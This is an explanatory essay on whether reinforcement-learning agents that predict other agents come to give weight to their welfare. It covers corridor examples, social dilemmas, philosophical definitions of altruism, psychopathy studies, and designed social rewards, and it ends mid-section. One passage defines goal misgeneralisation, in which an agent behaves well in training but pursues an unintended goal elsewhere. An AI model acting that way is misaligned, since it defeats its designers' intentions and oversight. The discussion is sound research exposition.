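# Do reinforcement-learning agents that model other minds come to care about them, and how would one test it?

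## Reinforcement learning among other agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right action. It tries different actions and shifts toward those that bring more of a numerical reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies the same method to several programs acting in one environment, such as players in a game, cars at a junction, or robots in a warehouse. These programs often learn to predict what the others will do, because the others' actions affect their own reward. It is much less clear whether they also come to give any weight to how the others fare.

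### One agent in a corridor

In a simple example, a corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The *agent*, the program that makes the decisions, starts on square 3. An apple lies on square 5. At each step the agent receives an *observation* (here, only the number of the square it stands on) and picks an *action*, left or right. The environment moves the agent and returns a *reward*, which is 10 if the agent reaches the apple and 0 otherwise. Reaching the apple ends the episode. Square 2 holds a pressure plate, which for now does nothing.

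What the agent learns to maximise is the *discounted return*, the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards shrunk:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and in this example it is 0.9. Walking straight to the apple gives no reward on the first step and 10 on the second, so the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Stepping left onto the plate and then walking back delays the apple to the fourth step, so the return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, which is 1.71 less.

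A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions given what it observes. It may assign probabilities to actions rather than fix one. A *value function* gives the expected return from each square under a given policy. For the policy "always go right", the values are 10 on square 4, 9 on square 3, 8.1 on square 2 and 7.29 on square 1. Each value equals the next reward plus 0.9 times the value of the square the agent moves to.

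The agent starts without these numbers. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in situation s, and after every step it moves that estimate part of the way toward what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the situation after the step, and the maximum is over the actions available there. In this example, the learning rate α is 0.5 and every estimate starts at zero. The first walk to the apple raises the estimate for "right on square 4" to 5 and leaves the rest at zero. On the next walk, "right on square 3" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, and "right on square 4" to 7.5. With more walks, and some random steps so that the agent also tries going left, the estimates for square 3 settle at 9 for right and 7.29 for left. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

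The bracket contains only the agent's own reward and its own estimates of later reward. Another agent's good or bad fortune can affect what the agent learns only by changing one of these.

### What changes when another agent learns too

We now call the agent A and add an identical corridor next door with an agent B in it. The only new rule is that stepping on the plate in either corridor drops a second apple, also worth 10, onto square 5 of the other. If A makes the detour, it doubles B's harvest but delays A's own. B can do the same for A.

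The usual formal model is a Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how the state changes given all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. A's return depends on B. If B steps on its plate first with probability p, walking straight to square 5 earns A an expected 9 + 9p. This expected return is 13.5 early in training, when B moves at random, and 9 once B has learned to head straight for its own apple. The estimate A had learned is then wrong, although nothing in A's corridor has changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) surveys the methods for coping with it.

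It also means that the best policy may depend on the co-players' policies. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives the standard definition of an agent's *best response* as the set of policies that maximise its own expected discounted return, given the policies of its co-players. The co-players' returns are not part of this objective. Because the best response is a set, several quite different policies can qualify.

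### Three ways to assign the reward

So far each agent gets the reward for its own apples, but a designer could assign the rewards differently. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) sorts multi-agent problems by how rewards are assigned. In cooperative problems all agents share one reward, in competitive problems the rewards sum to zero, and in mixed-motive problems the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. One type can occur inside another, as when two teams compete and the members of each team share a reward.

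The corridors can run under any of the three reward schemes. With separate rewards, each agent gets the value of its own apples. With a shared reward, both get the total. With opposed rewards, each gets the value of its own apples minus the value of the other's. In the table, "helps" means making the detour over the plate.

| What the agents do | Separate rewards (A, B) | Shared reward (each) | Opposed rewards (A, B) |
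|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 14.58, 14.58 | 29.16 | 0, 0 |
| Only A helps | 7.29, 18 | 25.29 | −10.71, 10.71 |
| Only B helps | 18, 7.29 | 25.29 | 10.71, −10.71 |
| Neither helps | 9, 9 | 18 | 0, 0 |

A's detour is the same movement in every column, and it always brings B the same apple. Under the shared reward, B's apple also counts as reward for A, so the detour raises A's return whatever B does (from 18 to 25.29, or from 25.29 to 29.16), and an agent that cared nothing for B would learn it. Under opposed rewards, the detour lowers A's return by 10.71 whatever B does, and an agent that makes it has probably not finished learning. Separate rewards are the interesting case, because the detour lowers A's return by 1.71 or 3.42, depending on B, and raises B's return by more. Someone who saw A step on the plate but did not know the reward could not tell which case they were watching.

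The separate-rewards column is a *social dilemma*. Each agent does better by not helping, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual help (14.58) to none (9). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, state the conditions with four letters: R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, S for the sucker who cooperates alone, and T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator. A game is a social dilemma when

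- R > P and R > S;
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear).

The corridors have R = 14.58, P = 9, S = 7.29 and T = 18. They meet every condition and include both greed and fear, so they are a Prisoner's Dilemma. A game with only greed is Chicken, and one with only fear is the Stag Hunt, where an agent would cooperate if it could rely on its partner to do the same.

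### What self-interested learners do

In real environments, cooperating is seldom a single action. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined *sequential* social dilemmas, in which cooperation and defection are whole policies that unfold over many steps, and the inequalities apply to the returns those policies earn against each other. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples on a grid for 1 point each, and the apples grow back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits take the other out of play for a while. Hits earn no points, so an agent gains from them only by having the apples to itself while the other is out.

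Each agent was a separate Q-learning network, rewarded for the apples it collected. After 40 million steps, agents trained where apples regrew slowly, or where a hit removed a rival for a long time, fired often, while those trained where apples were plentiful fired less. In the companion game Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey, and when one catches it, the other is also rewarded if it is nearby. The wolves hunted together more when the reward for a joint capture was higher or the area that counted as nearby was larger.

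Both the peaceful gatherers and the wolves followed the payoffs, so it would be a mistake to call the gatherers considerate or the wolves loyal. They also didn't need a separate idea of one another, because each learner treated the other as part of the environment and its policy used only its current view. An agent's conduct toward others can therefore change a great deal, for better or worse, without any change in what it values.

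These experiments are nearly a decade old, but researchers still use the paradigm. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a suite of such environments to run faster. They checked that each one is a dilemma with Schelling diagrams, which plot what a cooperator and a defector earn against the number of others who cooperate.

In later theoretical work, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) also found cooperation between learners who each have an immediate incentive to exploit the other. *Collective cooperative intelligence* models two learners who share an environment that can collapse. Every defection raises the chance of collapse, and a collapse hurts both learners until the environment recovers. With a discount factor below 0.7, the learners ended in full defection from any starting point. Above 0.85, they ended in full cooperation. Between these values, both outcomes were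 stable, and the starting strategies determined which one the learners reached. When the researchers slowly raised and then lowered the discount factor while the agents kept learning, cooperation began at about 0.83 and ended only at 0.7.

Patience about an agent's own future rewards was enough to produce this result, without reciprocity or any reward for the other agent's welfare. The corridors show a weaker version of the effect, since at γ = 0.99 the detour reduces A's return by about 0.20 instead of 1.71. Reciprocity can also give A a reason to help. If A and B met repeatedly and B copied A's last choice (tit-for-tat), a patient A would do better by helping, because a run of mutual help brings A more reward than a run of mutual neglect.

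### Partial observation and memory

In Gathering, each agent saw only a window of the grid, 15 squares long and 10 squares wide, in front of it. Such *partial observation* is the normal case. An agent that cannot see the whole state has to fill in the rest from what it saw earlier, so in general its policy should depend on its history of observations and not just the latest one.

Two changes to the corridors give A a purely selfish reason to predict B. First, the second apple lands one step late, after an agent walking straight to square 5 has already finished with one apple. Second, a side passage connects square 4 to square 5 and takes one step longer than the direct route. If B has stepped on its plate, the side passage brings A both apples, worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2; otherwise it brings 8.1. The direct route brings 9 in either case, so the side passage is the better choice whenever the chance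 that B helped exceeds one in nine.

Suppose also that a gap in the wall at square 3 lets A see which way B is facing at the start, and that A sees only wall from square 4. A policy that uses only the current observation must treat every arrival at square 4 alike. If B helps half the time, the best such policy always takes the side passage and averages 12.15. A policy that remembers which way B was facing takes the side passage only when B faced the plate, and averages 12.6.

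*Recurrent* neural networks have that kind of memory. The network keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest observation, then uses it to choose an action. No one specifies what the numbers should represent. Training adjusts the network toward higher return, so the hidden state tends to retain information that helped increase return, which can include facts about other agents.

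### From predicting others to caring about them

An observer can see which way B faces, but other useful facts are often hidden. What another agent will do next depends on what it wants and on what it has or hasn't seen. *Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the capacity to attribute perceptions, beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Suppose B sees its apple on square 5 and turns away, and someone then moves the apple to square 1. An observer who tracks only the apple will expect B to go left to square 1, while one with a theory of mind will expect B to go right to square 5, where it last saw the apple. Barfuss and colleagues list theory of mind among the mechanisms whose effect on learned cooperation is still an open research problem.

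An agent trained only on its own reward can therefore have good reason to work out what others see and want. Does that also give it any reason to have *concern* for them, meaning to give their welfare weight in its choices for their own sake?

The corridor calculation suggests not. With separate rewards, one meeting and γ = 0.9, A loses at least 1.71 each time it steps on the plate for B's benefit, so training pushes against that tendency. But this argument applies only when helping lowers A's return. At γ = 1 the detour doesn't lower it, so helping and not helping are both best responses for A, and the reward favors neither. Training is also finite, and it acts only on what a network does in the situations it meets during training. A network that has learned to detect B's need for some selfish purpose might respond to that need in other situations, where no reward has encouraged or discouraged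 doing so. Whether trained agents do anything like this is an empirical question, and testing it requires a definition of concern strict enough to exclude the wolves.

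## What counts as inclusive concern and what only looks like it

Suppose A, in its corridor, steps on the plate and B gets a second apple. A has helped B, whatever its reason. A may also know something about B, for instance that B has not eaten. B's hunger may set off a similar state in A. And A may give weight to how B fares for B's own sake. In people these four things often go together, and the everyday word "empathy" covers several of them, but an agent can have one without the others, so each needs its own name.

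An agent *models* another when it carries internal information about what the other perceives, believes, wants or needs that goes beyond the other's visible position and movement. *Emotional contagion* is catching another's feeling, as newborns do when they cry at the sound of another baby crying. *Help* is anything an agent does that leaves another better off. *Concern* means giving weight to another's welfare for its own sake when making choices, not only as a means to one's own reward. *Instrumental help* is help given because it raises the helper's own expected reward. It was the only kind of help anyone could detect among the wolves that hunted together in Wolfpack.

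The phrase "for its own sake" is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains it by distinguishing instrumental desires from ultimate ones. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the best place for one is on Main Street comes to want to go there. That desire is instrumental, because the person has it only because they believe that satisfying it will lead to something else they want. A desire that doesn't come from such reasoning is ultimate. On what the entry calls the standard account, altruism is an ultimate desire for another's well-being, and egoism is the view that all ultimate desires are self-interested. Egoism could be false without anyone being altruistic. Bishop Joseph Butler noted in the eighteenth century that a person bent on revenge wants someone else harmed, which is neither self-interested nor kind. So showing that an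 agent is unselfish isn't enough to show that it cares about others.

Other definitions of altruism are broader. For biologists, an organism behaves altruistically if it lowers its own fitness and raises another's, even if it has no mind. Some social scientists count any act that benefits others and leaves the agent worse off, with no foreseeable way to make up the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism notes that, in this sense, a mother bear that risks her life for her cubs is an altruist even if she doesn't act for their sake. By the same definition, a half-trained agent that moves over the plate by accident would also be an altruist.

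The definition depends on which facts affect the agent's choices, so it can apply to a neural network even though the network may have no desires in the human sense. If B's welfare matters to A only because it affects A's reward, A should stop helping when that connection is cut in a way A can detect. If A keeps helping, and its help still follows what B needs, then B's welfare probably has some weight of its own in A's choices, though this wouldn't show whether A feels anything.

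### How much an agent must know in order to care

Philosophers disagree about how much one must understand other minds to feel concern for others. Some say not at all, and others say one must be able to imagine oneself in another's position. Shaun Nichols takes a middle position in *Mindreading and the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Altruistic Motivation* (2001). He argues that altruistic motivation depends on a "Concern Mechanism", a basic emotional system that "requires only a minimal capacity for mindreading" (attributing mental states to others).

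A related draft by Nichols, *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, gives the full argument, starting with the simplest rival, emotional contagion. If another person's crying is merely unpleasant to hear, it is like bad music from a stereo. The listener can try the knobs until it stops, without knowing any electronics, or leave the room. But Daniel Batson's experiments, which compared easy and difficult escape, found that people often help even when they could easily leave. Nichols infers that something in the helper outlasts the sights and sounds, and the obvious candidate is the thought that the other person is in distress. He also imagines aliens who find human moans unpleasant but don't believe that humans have minds. They might do a good deal to stop the moaning, but it would be odd to call them altruistic.

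So concern seems to need some mindreading, but Nichols argues from child development that it doesn't need much. One-year-olds bring a cup or a teddy bear to a crying friend. In a study that trained mothers to record their children's reactions, children of 13 to 15 months responded with concern to 9% of the distress they naturally came across, and children of 23 to 25 months to 25%. Yet children under four usually fail tests like the example in which someone moves an apple while B is turned away. Autistic children also tend to do badly on such tests. In one experiment, a parent pretended to hit her finger with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely than the other children to notice, but they comforted the parent as often. That comparison is weak, because few children in any group offered comfort.

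The mechanism Nichols proposes takes in a representation such as "John is in pain" and puts out an emotion that motivates help. He leaves open what the emotion is. It may be a distinctive feeling of sympathy, or it may be distress of the helper's own, brought on by the thought of the other's distress. The second possibility looks like selfishness at one remove, so Nichols separates three things that people call egocentric:

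- Psychological egoism is the claim that all of a creature's basic motives derive from its own feelings.
- Ethical egocentrism is helping only after concluding that it will benefit oneself.
- Mindreading egocentrism is failing to grasp that others have different likes and beliefs.

On his account, only ethical egocentrism rules out altruistic motivation. A toddler who offers a sad adult a doll has misjudged what adults find comforting, but may still want the adult to feel better. The same reasoning applies to trained agents. An agent's help is instrumental if it helps only to the extent that it expects to gain. Acting on an internal signal doesn't make the help instrumental, because any concern an agent has must work through one.

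If Nichols is right, an agent could be concerned for another with little more than a detector for the other's distress, provided the detector affects the agent's behavior. An elaborate model of the other's beliefs and plans would be neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Psychopathy and what researchers dispute about it

Nichols cites psychopaths as the opposite case, knowing without caring. In studies by Blair, psychopaths took others' perspectives about as well as other adults, but their skin responses to signs of distress were much weaker than their responses to threats. Non-psychopathic offenders responded about equally to both. For Nichols, the two cases form a double dissociation, in which each capacity can be impaired while the other remains.

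Later evidence is more mixed. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* (2022) found no overall relation between inmates' psychopathy scores and their ability to judge mental states from photographs of eyes. In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) agree that most studies find theory of mind intact, but argue that psychopaths don't take another's perspective automatically. Brain imaging by Meffert and colleagues, described in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (2021), is consistent with this. When adults with psychopathy passively watched a hand being hurt, their neural response overlapped less with their response to their own pain than it did in controls. When the researchers told them to imagine what the person felt, the overlap was similar to that of controls.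 These findings suggest that psychopaths have the capacity for empathy but are less likely to use it without a prompt.

Pooled results suggest that psychopathy and antisocial behavior are both linked to lower affective empathy (sharing feelings) and lower cognitive empathy (understanding them), but to different degrees. In *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, a meta-analysis of 477 records, Campos, Pasion and colleagues found that people higher in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. Antisocial groups showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.43 lower on cognitive empathy and 0.11 lower on affective empathy.

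These studies test how well people understand others or share their feelings, neither of which is the same as concern. Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, measured concern separately, with a questionnaire about sympathy for unfortunate others. Men with high psychopathy scores reported less concern and less perspective taking than men with low scores. When the researchers controlled for each of these while testing the other, only the difference in concern remained. This is about the closest match to the distinction needed here, but both measures are self-reports. The interpersonal and affective part of the psychopathy checklist also includes reduced empathy, so some of the link between psychopathy and low concern comes from how psychopathy is scored.

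The most serious objection comes from a systematic review by Larsen and colleagues (2025), summarised in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*. The review found little evidence that psychopathic people lack empathy. It collected 1,672 reported effects from 66 studies of people assessed with the same family of checklists. Only 182 of these effects, about 11%, were statistically significant, and the share was even lower in studies with more statistical power. Counting significant results is a crude method because it doesn't account for the size of the effects, but the reviewers judged the reporting too poor for a proper meta-analysis. Many of the tests also asked people to recognise emotions. Nichols would expect null results on those tests, so only the null results for affective empathy threaten his argument.

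This literature supports, at most, the view that understanding and concern vary partly independently. It does not prove that psychopaths understand others perfectly and care nothing for them. If Larsen and colleagues are right, psychopathy may not be a good illustration even of this partial independence.

The separation is easier to demonstrate in software, because a designer can set the two parts independently. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) built agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each agent predicts its opponent's next move from the history of play, and a separate parameter, λ (lambda), sets how much the opponent's expected payoff counts in its own choice. At λ = 0 the agents mostly defected, and better learning about the opponent made little difference. They kept cooperating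 when both had a high enough λ, but if only one had a high λ, the other exploited it. The researchers chose λ by hand, so the agents did not come to care through training. Active inference is also a different framework from reinforcement learning. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can predict another and act on the prediction without giving any weight to the other's payoff.

### The welfare weight

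The same idea gives a way of putting a number on concern. An agent A has *welfare weight* w toward B if it acts as if it were maximising its own return plus w times B's return. With more agents, A acts as if it were maximising

G(A) + w(B) × G(B) + w(C) × G(C) + …

where G is each agent's discounted return and every other agent has its own weight. G(B) has to count what happens to B itself, which in the corridors means the apples B eats. Otherwise a designer could give A a weight of 1 simply by adding B's apples to A's reward.

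An agent with a weight w of 0 is indifferent to another's apple, while one with a weight of 1 values it as much as its own. An agent with a negative weight is spiteful and will give something up to make the other worse off. Albarracin and colleagues use a single parameter, λ = w / (1 + w), which rescales w over the positive range, so λ = 0.5 corresponds to w = 1. Their paper also discusses separate weights for self and other, which allow for spite.

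In the corridors with separate rewards, if B walks straight to its apple, A's detour lowers A's return by 1.71 and raises B's by 9. A should therefore help if w, its weight on B's return, is above 1.71 / 9, or 0.19. If B is making its own detour, A loses 3.42 and B gains 7.29, so the threshold rises to 0.47. An agent with a weight of 0.3 would therefore help B when B doesn't help it, but not when B does. An agent seeking repayment would tend to do the opposite.

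The thresholds depend on how much return A loses by helping. At γ = 0.99 the detour lowers A's return by only about 0.20, and a weight of 0.02 is enough when B goes straight. An agent may help with hardly any concern for B if it loses very little, and may refuse despite some concern if it loses more. To estimate w, a tester has to vary A's loss and B's gain and find the point at which the agent switches.

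The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It assumes that each extra unit of B's welfare counts the same, whereas an agent might care about B starving but not about B's tenth apple. It also needs a common unit. Apples work for two identical agents, but there is no agreed way to convert between, say, a robot's lost time and a dog's pain. In such cases a tester may learn only whether w is above zero, or whether it is larger for one recipient than for another.

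A positive weight w counts as concern if it remains positive when helping no longer serves the agent's own reward. A positive w in one situation does not prove concern, because the formula describes choices, and several motives can produce the same choices.

### Whose welfare has weight

"Inclusive concern" is used here to mean concern that extends beyond training partners, kin and those able to repay, to any being whose welfare is at stake. It is not an established technical term. In the formula, inclusiveness depends on which others have a weight w above zero, not on how large those weights are.

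Suppose one agent gives its training partner a weight of 0.9 and everyone else zero, while another gives every being it meets a weight of 0.05. The first will make large sacrifices for its partner but walk past a stranger it could save by giving up almost nothing. The second won't make the detour for anyone at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 it will make it for whoever is next door and walking straight to its apple. The second agent's concern is inclusive but weak. Which agent is the better neighbour depends on who needs help and how much the helper has to give up.

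Human concern is wide but uneven. In a 1975 study by Krebs, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who watched someone suffer were more willing to make sacrifices to help when they believed the sufferer was similar to them. People also help stray cats, which are not similar to them and will not repay them. The weight an agent gives to others could depend on their similarity to it, their membership of its team, or whatever features its training partners happened to share. Testing the agent only with those partners would not distinguish between these possibilities.

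A tester can't try every being, so a claim of inclusive concern is always partly a prediction about recipients the agent hasn't met. The most informative recipients to test are those that were absent from training and have nothing to give back. Testers also face the question of which beings have a welfare. Experiments with trained agents mostly avoid it by treating the other agent's reward as its welfare. This works as a stand-in, but it doesn't show whether a program can fare well or badly.

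### Why the training reward does not settle the matter

Knowing an agent's reward is not enough to know what it cares about. If A earned reward only for its own apples, it doesn't follow that it wants its own apples, and if it earned reward for the total, it doesn't follow that it wants everyone to eat. The reward is a signal that adjusts the network during training. When training stops, the agent acts on its observations and on the dispositions those adjustments produced. Several dispositions that earned equal reward in the training situations may lead to quite different behaviour in other situations.

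Suppose A has trained under the shared reward, always starting on square 3, with the plate on square 2 and a hungry B next door. It now makes the detour every time. It might have learned any of the following:

- a fixed routine, left once and then right three times;
- to make a second apple appear in the other corridor;
- to get B fed.

All of these agents earn exactly the same reward in training, so we can't tell from the reward record which one we have. If we move the plate to square 1, the routine misses it, and B gets nothing extra. If we put the plate back and take B away, an agent that wants a second apple to appear still makes the detour, though no one will eat the apple, while an agent that wants B fed goes straight. If we then bring B back but lock it in, and put a lever in A's corridor that opens B's door, only the agent that wants B fed has any reason to pull the lever, if it can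 work out what the lever does. Machine-learning researchers use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases in which an agent behaves well in training but, in a new setting, competently pursues something its designer did not intend.

An agent that learned for selfish reasons to respond to another's need may keep responding in situations where this earns it nothing. Training tends to remove dispositions that regularly lose reward, so this kind of concern can survive mainly where it loses the agent little reward or arises too rarely for training to have corrected it.

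Philosophers have debated a version of this problem for living creatures. Piccinini and Schulz (2019), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observe that learning from reward can instil new desires as well as new behaviour. Someone rewarded by others for wanting them to do well may come to want it for its own sake. They call such desires "non-classical" altruism, because the desire is for another's good but its origin is selfish. Their category also includes purely instrumental desires to help, which the definition of concern used here excludes. The definition does include ultimate desires with a selfish origin. If that origin ruled out concern, no reinforcement learner could qualify, whatever the tests showed, because everything it does originates in reward.

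### Five explanations of one helpful act

Chakroff and Young (2014) list reasons people help: expected repayment, social credit, avoiding bad social consequences, practical gain such as a tax write-off, and a selfless wish for the other to be better off. For trained agents, social credit and practical gain can go under repayment, while a team reward and habit need entries of their own. The table starts from one observation, A stepping on the plate for B, and shows what each explanation predicts when something changes.

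| Why A helps | B can no longer repay, and A can tell | The cost to A goes up | A newcomer takes B's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | A still helps | A helps until its loss exceeds B's gain | A helps if the newcomer's apples count toward A's reward |
| Expected repayment | A stops | A helps until its loss exceeds the expected repayment | A helps if the newcomer can repay |
| Habit from training | A still helps | A still helps, unless further training changes the habit | A helps if the scene resembles training, even if the newcomer needs nothing |
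| Relief of A's own distress | A still helps | A looks for cheaper relief, such as turning away | A helps if the newcomer's distress upsets it and is hard to avoid |
| Concern | A still helps | A helps until its loss exceeds w times B's gain | A helps if w is above zero for the newcomer |

Helping someone who can't repay is weaker evidence of concern than it sounds, because it rules out only one of the five explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a habitual system in people that repeats whatever had the highest expected value in past experience, including helping, even after the rewards have stopped. Varying how much reward A must give up to help distinguishes habit from motives that are sensitive to that amount. Team reward and a concern of w = 1 give the same predictions in the first two columns, and testing A with a newcomer outside the team may not distinguish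 them either, because A could care about B and nobody else. In that case the tester has to keep B in place, remove B's apples from A's reward, and let A see that they no longer count.

It also matters that the agent knows repayment is impossible. In an experiment by Fultz and colleagues (1986), students read notes from a lonely newcomer called Janet and could volunteer to spend time with her. For some of them, sealed envelopes and anonymous forms ensured that nobody would learn if they refused. In that group, students told to imagine Janet's feelings still offered more help than those told to read objectively, which counts against fear of disapproval as the explanation. But the entry points out that a participant might believe God would know, and that helping to avoid divine punishment is still self-interested. A trained agent could likewise act as though it is always being scored, if it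 always was during training.

The table leaves out one motive that is neither selfish nor concerned, the wish to follow a rule. An agent that has absorbed the rule "step on the plate when someone is next door" might keep helping when it gets nothing in return, when helping leaves it worse off, and when the other is a stranger. It would behave differently from a concerned agent when the rule conflicts with the other's welfare, for example if the second apple were poisonous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research on human altruism has not begun to rule out explanations of this kind.

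An agent may help from several of these motives at once. Concern can be one of them, but some of the help must remain when the others are removed.

### Three cases

A skilled poker player estimates what her opponents hold, what they think she holds and how they will react to a large bet, and she uses these estimates to take their money. She models their minds in detail without showing any concern for them at the table. Placing zero weight on her opponents' welfare is enough to explain her play, so there is no need to suppose the weight is negative. To show spite, she would have to give up some of her own winnings just to make someone else lose more. Her play also tells us little about how she treats the same people after the game, since everyone has agreed to suspend ordinary kindness while playing. Likewise, a tester who had only watched an agent compete would learn little about how it treats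 others outside competition.

The paid nurse is a harder case. He recognises and relieves pain, and he is paid for it. He would resign if the hospital stopped paying him, but he may still give his patients' welfare moderate weight, just not enough to work forty unpaid hours a week. The definition excludes help given *only* as a means to reward, so the useful evidence comes from choices that his pay doesn't affect, such as whether he goes back to adjust a pillow when nobody will know, or stops for a stranger who has collapsed at the bus stop. Even these might reflect a rule of professional duty rather than concern. Payment may also change the motive it accompanies. Some evidence from toddlers, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that rewarding them for helping weakens their own inclination to help.

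The last case is an agent that helps because it mistakes another for itself. A robot might see a second robot of the same model with a nearly empty battery, take the image for its own reflection, and send for a charger. Its choices imply a welfare weight of 1 toward the other robot. But it is trying to protect its own welfare, and it may stop helping once it learns that there are two robots. The distinction depends on numerical identity, being one and the same individual, rather than qualitative identity, being alike. A woman of 30 who saves for herself at 70 is not being altruistic, even if she expects to have changed greatly by then.

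Some psychologists have suggested that human empathy works like the robot's mistake, and that we stop distinguishing ourselves from others when we feel for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the evidence unconvincing. In the tests, people choose between pictures of overlapping circles, say how readily they would use the word "we", or rate how similar they are to the other person. None of these shows that anyone believes two bodies are one individual. The same caution applies to trained networks, since a network might use much of the same machinery to register its own need and another's and still keep track of which is which. One could test this by giving the agent a single charger and two flat batteries, its own and the other robot's, and seeing whether it treats this as a choice between two robots.

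## First check: what the agent was rewarded for

An agent may help others simply because its designers rewarded it for helping, so the first thing to check is the training reward. A *social reward* is a training reward that contains a term for other agents' rewards or states. If an agent trained on one later helps the partner it was rewarded for helping, that shows the training worked, but it isn't evidence that agents come to care about others by learning to predict them.

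The environment's rules can hide a social reward, so it helps to run a comparison as well as read the reward code. One can record agent A's actions in one episode, then replay them twice, once with B doing well and once with B doing badly. If A's total reward differs between the replays, it depends somehow on how B does. The weight that the designers built in is this difference divided by what the same improvement would add to A's reward if it happened to A. In the corridors, this weight is 0 under separate rewards, 1 under the shared reward and −1 under opposed rewards. The weight w in A's actual choices may differ from this.

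### Adding another's reward to one's own

The most direct design mixes the two rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents on

U(A) = (1 − α) × R(A) + α × R(B)

where R is what each agent earns in the game and α is A's level of prosociality. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it counts both rewards equally, and at 1 it ignores its own. The built-in weight is α / (1 − α), the same conversion as for Albarracin and colleagues' λ.

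The researchers did this because even a designer who cares only about their own agent's payoff may want to make it prosocial. In a Stag Hunt, two agents do best by hunting together, but a lone hunter gets gored, and agents that learn only from their own reward often end up foraging because it is safer. In the simplest version, joint hunters get 2 each, a forager gets 1 whatever the other does, and a lone hunter gets, say, −2. A selfish agent should then hunt only if it thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to hunt too. At α = 0.5 this threshold falls to 37.5%, because the agent also counts the harm to its partner if the partner hunts alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that if even one of the two agents is prosocial enough, learning leads to joint hunting.

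In the simple two-player game, pairs with one prosocial agent did almost as well as pairs with two. With five agents in a star-shaped network, making only the central one prosocial helped a great deal, but when all five were connected to each other, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's payoff, the agents coordinated poorly even when all of them were prosocial. In a grid version where the stag chases the nearest agent, one prosocial agent made little difference, because the agent being chased tended to run into the stag alone and learned to avoid it. The designers set the weight on other agents' rewards, but the agents still had to learn when and how to hunt, so an agent can have a social reward and fail to learn the helpful behaviour.

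Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that in a social dilemma a selfish partner may exploit a prosocial agent. They kept α at 0.5 or below because an agent that weights its partner's reward above its own may choose outcomes that lower their combined reward.

Psychologists call how a person weighs their own payoff against another's a *social value orientation*. They often express it as an angle, with 0° for someone who counts only their own payoff and 45° for someone who counts both equally. If an agent maximised cos θ times its own reward plus sin θ times the other's, the built-in weight on the other's reward, relative to its own, would be tan θ, or about 0.58 at 30°. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues place work by McKee and colleagues (2020) in this family, because the designers fix each agent's orientation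 in advance as an input to the experiment.

### Rewarding equality

A designer can also penalise differences between agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula from behavioural economics, which for two agents is

U(A) = R(A) − envy × max(R(B) − R(A), 0) − guilt × max(R(A) − R(B), 0)

Envy and guilt are numbers the designer chooses. With more agents, A's penalty is an average over the others. Agents in a video game earn rewards at different moments, so the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards fade, and let every agent see everyone's totals.

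Their strongest results came with envy at 5 and guilt at 0.05. When A is ahead, a guilt of 0.05 gives B's reward a weight of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05. When A is behind, an envy of 5 gives B's reward a weight of −5 / 6, or about −0.83. A then gains by giving up as much as 0.83 of its own reward to take 1 away from B, which is spite by the definitions used here.

The researchers tested groups of five in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them are left, and never grow back in an area the agents have stripped. Agents in both games could fine one another. Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves failed in both games. In Cleanup, guilt raised cooperation but envy didn't. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one agent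 in five had it, because the envious agent fined others when they over-harvested.

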